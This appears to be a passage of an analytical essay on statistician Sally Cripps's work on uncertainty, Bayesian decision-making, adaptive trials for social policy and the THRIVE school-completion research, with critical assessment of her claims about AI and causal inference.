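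$$P(E \mid D) = \sum_{M} p(M \mid D)\int P(E \mid D, \theta, M)\,p(\theta \mid D, M)\,d\theta$$

The term $P(E \mid D, \theta, M)$ is the inherent uncertainty, given a model $M$ and its parameters $\theta$. The integral averages over the parameters, and the sum averages over the models. The weakness is that the sum includes only models that somebody has thought of, and the formula still gives an answer if all of them are badly wrong. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte use the term "knowledge uncertainty" for this fourth situation, in which no useful model exists and data are often missing too.

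Their example is the wild horses of Kosciuszko National Park in New South Wales, where people have argued for over half a century about how many should stay. A 2020 helicopter survey put the population between 9,000 and 22,000, with 14,000 as the quoted figure, and this range is an example of parameter uncertainty. The deeper problem is that no established model connects the number of horses to the damage they do, and deer and other invasive species damage the park too.

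Cripps and Durrant-Whyte advise starting with whatever is known, however trivial. People broadly agreed that about 350 horses a year could be rehomed. A herd of roughly 3,000 produces that many foals a year, so rehoming could hold it steady. At the same birth rate, even 9,000 horses, the survey's lowest estimate, would produce about 1,050 foals a year, so rehoming alone could not stop the herd from growing. This calculation does not show how many horses the park can bear. To find that out, the management plan called for continuous drone counts and the use of aerial images to monitor damage. Either Cripps or Durrant-Whyte helped develop the plan, but they do not say which of them did.

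The next step is to collect the data that would teach the most. Suppose $\theta$ is the unknown quantity and $x_l$ is the result of a sample at location $l$. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte choose the location with the largest expected information gain:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\theta \mid D, x_l) - \log p(\theta \mid D)\right]$$

This is how far the result should shift beliefs about $\theta$, averaged over the possible results, each weighted by its probability under current beliefs. For example, suppose either horses or deer cause most of the damage to a riverbank, and both are equally likely. The uncertainty is then 1 bit. A test that is right 90% of the time, whichever animal is responsible, reduces it to 0.47 bits on average, a gain of 0.53 bits. A test that is right 60% of the time gains only 0.03 bits. It would take at least 19 independent weaker tests to gain as much as one stronger test,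 so the stronger test is better value unless it costs many times more. The formula leaves out cost, so a park manager would have to add it.

This rule is hard to apply to knowledge uncertainty, because calculating the expected gain requires a prior and a probability for each possible result, and these come from a model. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte demonstrate the calculation on drilling at Moomba, where geologists already have good models, rather than on the horses. In the park, managers would have to build a rough model of the damage from fenced plots and monitoring before the formula could guide what they measure next. Until then, the essay's advice is to keep decisions adjustable and to be honest with the public about what nobody knows.

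## The Human Technology Institute and her views on AI, from 2022

In *HTI appoints renowned data scientist Dr Sally Cripps* (17 November 2022), UTS announced Cripps's move from Data61. She became Director, Technology, at the Human Technology Institute (HTI) and Professor of Mathematics and Statistics in the Faculty of Science. She joined HTI's founders, Nicholas Davis and Edward Santow, in the institute's senior leadership team.

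Later pages also list her as co-director. She can hold both titles because each of the three co-directors runs part of the institute. HTI's current leadership page lists Cripps under technology, Davis under strategy and operations, and Santow under policy and governance. The Royal Society of NSW's *Sally Cripps, Fellow (2023)* also lists her as a fellow of the society since 2023.

### What she thinks AI lacks

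When she joined UTS, Cripps said that the "superficial use" of conventional AI methods driven by big data was "totally inadequate" for complex social, economic and environmental problems. She was criticising the careless use of one family of methods on one kind of problem, not AI as a whole. She said this about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so she was not reacting to chatbots.

She set out her alternative in an online talk in May 2023, which took its title and much of its argument from her essay with Durrant-Whyte. Uncertainty "lies at the heart of AI", she said, because AI systems make decisions or help people make them, and nearly every decision depends on something unknown. A good system should assign probabilities to the unknowns and then choose the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much the decision maker values an outcome.

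One example in the talk showed how to calculate the dollar value of information, which the essay's formula for information gain does not measure. A company is looking for hot granite, and one site in 50 has it. Drilling costs $100 million and brings in $700 million if the granite is there. At a 2% chance of success, the company would lose $86 million on average, so it should not drill. It could first analyse a core sample, which comes back positive at 95% of sites with granite and 6% of sites without. A positive result raises the probability of granite to about 24%, and drilling is then worth $68 million on average. Only 7.8% of samples come back positive, so the sample is worth 7.8% of $68 million, or $5.3 million. Cripps supposed that it cost $10 million, which is more than it was worth.

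Another example was a real court case in which a defendant who had tried to assassinate a world leader pleaded insanity. Cripps started with a 1.5% probability that the defendant had schizophrenia, the rate in the general population. A brain scan showing atrophy raised the probability to 18.6%, and a sibling with schizophrenia raised it to about 60%. The result depends heavily on the starting probability, and the rate among people who attack world leaders may well be higher than 1.5%. The calculation also treats the scan and the family history as independent evidence. Making both assumptions explicit makes it easier for a lawyer to challenge them.

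In June 2023, Cripps, Fischer and colleagues (2023) applied this thinking to language models. They argued that tools such as ChatGPT are good at filling gaps between known values but do not help people understand causes, or how confident to be. They also worried that the demand for huge datasets encourages a lax attitude to privacy. Their example of a better system was a robot exploring the Moon, which starts with a rough belief about the landscape and a measure of its confidence, then moves in whichever direction will most reduce its uncertainty. The group, which included Davis and Santow, called for new rules on potentially dangerous AI but considered choosing the right tool just as important.

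Cripps was more specific at a forum that November, according to the transcript in UTS's *How AI working together with human intelligence can enhance scientific discovery* (2023). She divided AI into systems that mainly predict and systems that look for causes. She put ChatGPT in the first group and said its objective was fluency, not accuracy. Image classifiers are also in that group. One correctly identified a pig with probability 0.91, then labelled it an aeroplane after someone added noise designed to fool the classifier. She called predictive AI important and very useful, but "not a game changer" for scientific discovery. She had a similar view of causal methods, including her own work on childhood obesity, because without a physical model they need an experiment to establish causes. She thought the real advance would be a system that identifies what it does not know and runs experiments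 to find out, with humans "very firmly at the helm".

Her judgement of predictive AI has held up badly. In his *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*, Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, described language models that now reason across fields, solve scientific problems and write code. Systems trained to predict can evidently contribute to discovery, at least where people can check the answer quickly, as with a proof or a program. A model that writes code can also build and run a Bayesian analysis, so the line between predictive and causal AI is less clear than it was in 2023.

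This progress is much weaker evidence against her 2022 claim about social problems. Nobody can prove on paper that a mentoring program keeps teenagers in school, so somebody has to run the program and wait. A better model might help design the trial, but it cannot supply the results in advance. Cripps had not revised this view by June 2026. In *Submission to the House Standing Committee on Education*, Cripps, Grace and Francis (2026) told a parliamentary inquiry that predictive models can predict very well but do not show policymakers what works best, for which student, or why.

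She has said little about catastrophic risk. At the forum, she objected that the experts who warn of human extinction are not a random sample, because the media chose them to make headlines. She added that less than 5% of AI experts in a survey, which she did not name, agreed with them. Her point about sampling is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are right. By her own account of decisions, even a small probability can justify action if the loss is large enough. The June 2023 article suggested that people worried about losing control of AI may have missed "a more fundamental problem", the neglect of causes and uncertainty. Neither the talk nor the article discusses alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

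### Trials that change course

Cripps's main research program at HTI is THRIVE, which studies why some young people do not finish school and what would help them. UTS (2026) dates the program from 2023 to 2026, although UTS (2024) gives 12 August 2024 as the launch. The Paul Ramsay Foundation, which also supported the obesity project, has funded it for three and a half years. Cripps leads the quantitative work, and Rebekah Grace of Western Sydney University leads research on the experiences of students, families and teachers. The NSW Department of Education is the third partner.

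With THRIVE funding, Cripps, Lopatnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Adaptive Trials for Social Policy*, proposed a different way to test social programs. The standard method is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns participants to treatment or control by chance, usually under a design fixed in advance. A Bayesian adaptive trial (BAT) also assigns participants at random, but researchers can change the design as results arrive. It works as a loop:

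1. The researchers state a prior for the unknown effect $\theta$, such as how much tutoring improves marks. They can draw on earlier studies and on the opinions of teachers and families.
2. They agree on a utility $u$, which can give weight to better marks, lower costs and the knowledge gained.
3. They choose the action $a$, such as a number of tutoring hours, with the highest expected utility given the data $D$ so far:

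$$U(a) = \int\!\!\int u(a, \theta, y)\; p(y \mid \theta, a)\; p(\theta \mid D)\; dy\, d\theta$$

4. They observe the outcome $y$ and update their beliefs about $\theta$. The posterior becomes the prior for the next round.

The double integral averages over the true effect and the next result, which the researchers do not know. They also set a stopping rule before they start, such as stopping when the expected benefit of adding another school is less than its cost. The method evaluates only the next step, so it can miss an action whose benefit would come several rounds later.

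Cripps and her co-authors complain that an RCT only tells researchers whether a result is statistically significant. They cite a trial of two blood transfusion treatments that found no significant difference. A Bayesian reanalysis put the probability that one treatment was better at around 90%, which could be enough for a hospital to prefer it if the costs were similar. But they overstate the contrast, because a conventional trial also produces an estimate with a margin of error, and researchers can apply Bayes' rule to it afterwards, as in the transfusion example. However, researchers cannot adjust a fixed design in response to results during the trial.

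### The tutoring simulation

To demonstrate the value of adapting, Cripps and colleagues simulated a search for the best amount of after-school tutoring. No students took part. The computer generated results from a known curve, in which $x$ is the number of hours a month:

$$\theta(x) = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,6-x}}$$

Performance rises from about 1 without tutoring to about 2 at 12 hours, and the curve is steepest at 6 hours. Each observation is a point on the curve plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The trial estimates the curve from these observations using a Gaussian process prior, which favours smooth curves but allows many shapes, including ones in which more tutoring makes performance worse.

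The fixed trial spread 12 observations evenly between 0 and 12 hours. The adaptive trial chose its first number of hours at random, and after that always chose the number with the highest value of:

$$\mu(x) + 30\,\mu'(x) + 10\,\sigma(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the current estimate of performance, $\mu'$ is its slope and $\sigma$ is the remaining uncertainty. The first two terms raise the score for hours at which tutoring appears to work well, and the third raises it for hours about which little is known. If the researchers knew the true curve, the third term would vanish and the score at 6 hours would be 1.5 + 30 × 0.25 = 9.0. At 12 hours, students perform better but the curve is almost flat, so the score is only about 2.1.

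Cripps and colleagues report that the adaptive trial had less uncertainty after 6 observations than the fixed trial had after 12. Its estimate was also closer to the true curve around 6 hours.

This is a single simulation under favourable conditions. The full effect of tutoring is about ten times the noise in one observation, and real marks are likely to be much noisier. The saving also depends on where precision matters. In this kind of Gaussian process, the uncertainty at a point depends on how close the observations are to it, not on their values. The adaptive trial concentrated its observations around 6 hours, which made it more certain there and less certain about the rest of the curve. This is sensible if 6 hours is the right place to look.

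The best answer depends on the weight the team gave the slope, which was 30. With a weight of 2, the best answer under the true curve would be about 7 hours, and with a weight of 1 or less it would be 12. The slope is also a strange guide to how much tutoring to buy. Going from 6 to 8 hours improves performance by 0.38, exactly as much as going from 4 to 6, so a school has little reason to stop at 6. If the aim were the largest gain per hour of tutoring, the answer would be about 8 hours. A real trial would do better to include the price of tutoring in the utility, as Cripps did with the price of drilling.

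### Two objections to adaptive trials

Supporters of randomised controlled trials (RCTs) object that a Bayesian adaptive trial (BAT) depends on a model. In an RCT, random assignment makes the groups comparable, so a simple comparison needs few assumptions. A BAT also needs a likelihood that links the treatment to the results, and a poor one can produce misleading results. Cripps and colleagues consider this an advantage, because planners must state how they think a program works. Researchers can also include several rival theories and see which the data best support.

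That is a good reply only if one of the theories is roughly right. The simulation does not test what happens otherwise, since the trial's assumptions about noise match the simulated noise exactly. A team could limit the risk by also comparing the randomised groups without the model.

Critics also say that adaptive trials are unfair to people who join early, because later participants are more likely to receive the better treatment. This raises questions about justice and informed consent. Cripps and colleagues cite the reply that fixed trials often put future beneficiaries ahead of current participants too. They add that funders often demand promising evidence before paying for an RCT, in which case the control group goes without something that will probably help.

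These replies show that a fixed trial is not clearly fairer, but they don't solve the problem of consent. A family deciding whether to join in the first term would want to know that a child who joined in the third might get a better program.

### Belonging and finishing school

THRIVE's best-known finding comes from a survey, not a trial. In *Learning while doing*, Cripps, Gales and Lopatnikova (2025) argued that a sense of belonging at age 12 or 13 improves students' results and attendance more than programs aimed only at attendance, which many policies use to keep students in school. Two months later, UTS's *There’s a mathematical formula for finishing school well* (2025) went further and suggested that belonging may matter more than academic achievement, socio-economic status or supportive parenting.

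According to the June 2026 submission, the team used data on 1,286 students from the same national survey as the obesity study. The students were 12 or 13 in 2012, and the survey recorded whether they had finished school by age 19. It measured belonging with 12 questions, including whether students felt accepted and supported. As in the obesity study, the researchers searched for DAGs, or diagrams of possible causes, that could explain the data, this time using the top 100 million candidates.

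They looked for patterns across those graphs instead of using only the most probable one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three graphs have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and that only the second and third contain a path from belonging to finishing school. The most probable graph would suggest that belonging is irrelevant, yet the probability of a path is 60%. In the real analysis, there was consistently a path from belonging to finishing school. Belonging and academic performance were the two most central variables, and the estimated arrow between them ran from belonging to performance.

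This is a good reason to test programs that build belonging, but it does not show that they work. The survey was observational, with no students assigned to an attendance program, so its results cannot show whether belonging matters more than attendance interventions. A variable can also be central in a graph without having a large effect. The survey measured belonging and academic performance in the same year, so their timing does not show which influenced the other. Cripps said at the 2023 forum that such networks "just represent conditional independence", meaning they show which variables stop being related once others are known.

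The sample is another limitation because it includes about a quarter of the 4,983 children who joined that part of the survey, and families who stay for years may differ from those who leave. Including students with autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) also changed the estimated graph materially.

According to the submission, eliminating severe bullying would raise school completion by about one percentage point, or some 2,000 students in each year group, and save governments $670 million. This assumes that governments would save the full $335,000 cost of an average early leaver for each of these students. Early leavers often have other disadvantages that a school certificate would not remove, so the real saving could be smaller.

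Cripps and colleagues also blame inadequate analytical tools for poor results from education spending. The proportion of government school students who stay until Year 12, the final year, fell from 83.1% in 2018 to 73.6% in 2023, then rose to 75.4% in 2025. Better tools might have helped, but these figures are weak support for the diagnosis because Cripps and colleagues concede in the submission that the causes of both the fall and the rise "remain poorly understood".

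A later paper illustrates how hard it is to establish the direction of an effect. Lee, Quiroz and Cripps (2026), in *How does academic performance affect self-efficacy?*, used the same survey to study self-efficacy, a child's belief in their own ability to succeed. Parents rated their child's progress against classmates on a five-point scale. The model treats this rating as a rough reading of an underlying level of achievement, $y_2^*$, and relates it to self-efficacy, $y_1$:

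$$y_1 - \mathbf{x}^{\top}\beta_1 = \delta\,(y_2^* - \mathbf{x}^{\top}\beta_2) + e$$

The terms in $\mathbf{x}$ are the values expected from the child's circumstances, such as family and health, and $e$ is random error. If $\delta$ is positive, children who achieve more than expected also tend to have more self-efficacy than expected. Lee and colleagues found that the two outcomes differ markedly in the range of circumstances associated with them.

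They also show that their model is statistically equivalent to one in which the two outcomes are simply correlated, so an equation running from self-efficacy to achievement would fit the data just as well. They assume the direction and justify it partly with the causal analysis in the June submission, which they describe as using parents' assessments of achievement. If the belonging result relies on the same measure, it may partly reflect parents giving higher ratings to children who are happy at school.

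An experiment could settle more of this. In its August 2026 account of THRIVE, UTS describes data analysis and work with schools and communities, but no adaptive trial. Such a trial would face a delay that the tutoring simulation avoids, because a 12-year-old will not finish school for about six years. To adapt sooner, the researchers would have to judge programs by an earlier outcome, such as belonging. They would then be assuming that more belonging leads more students to finish school, which they still need to test.
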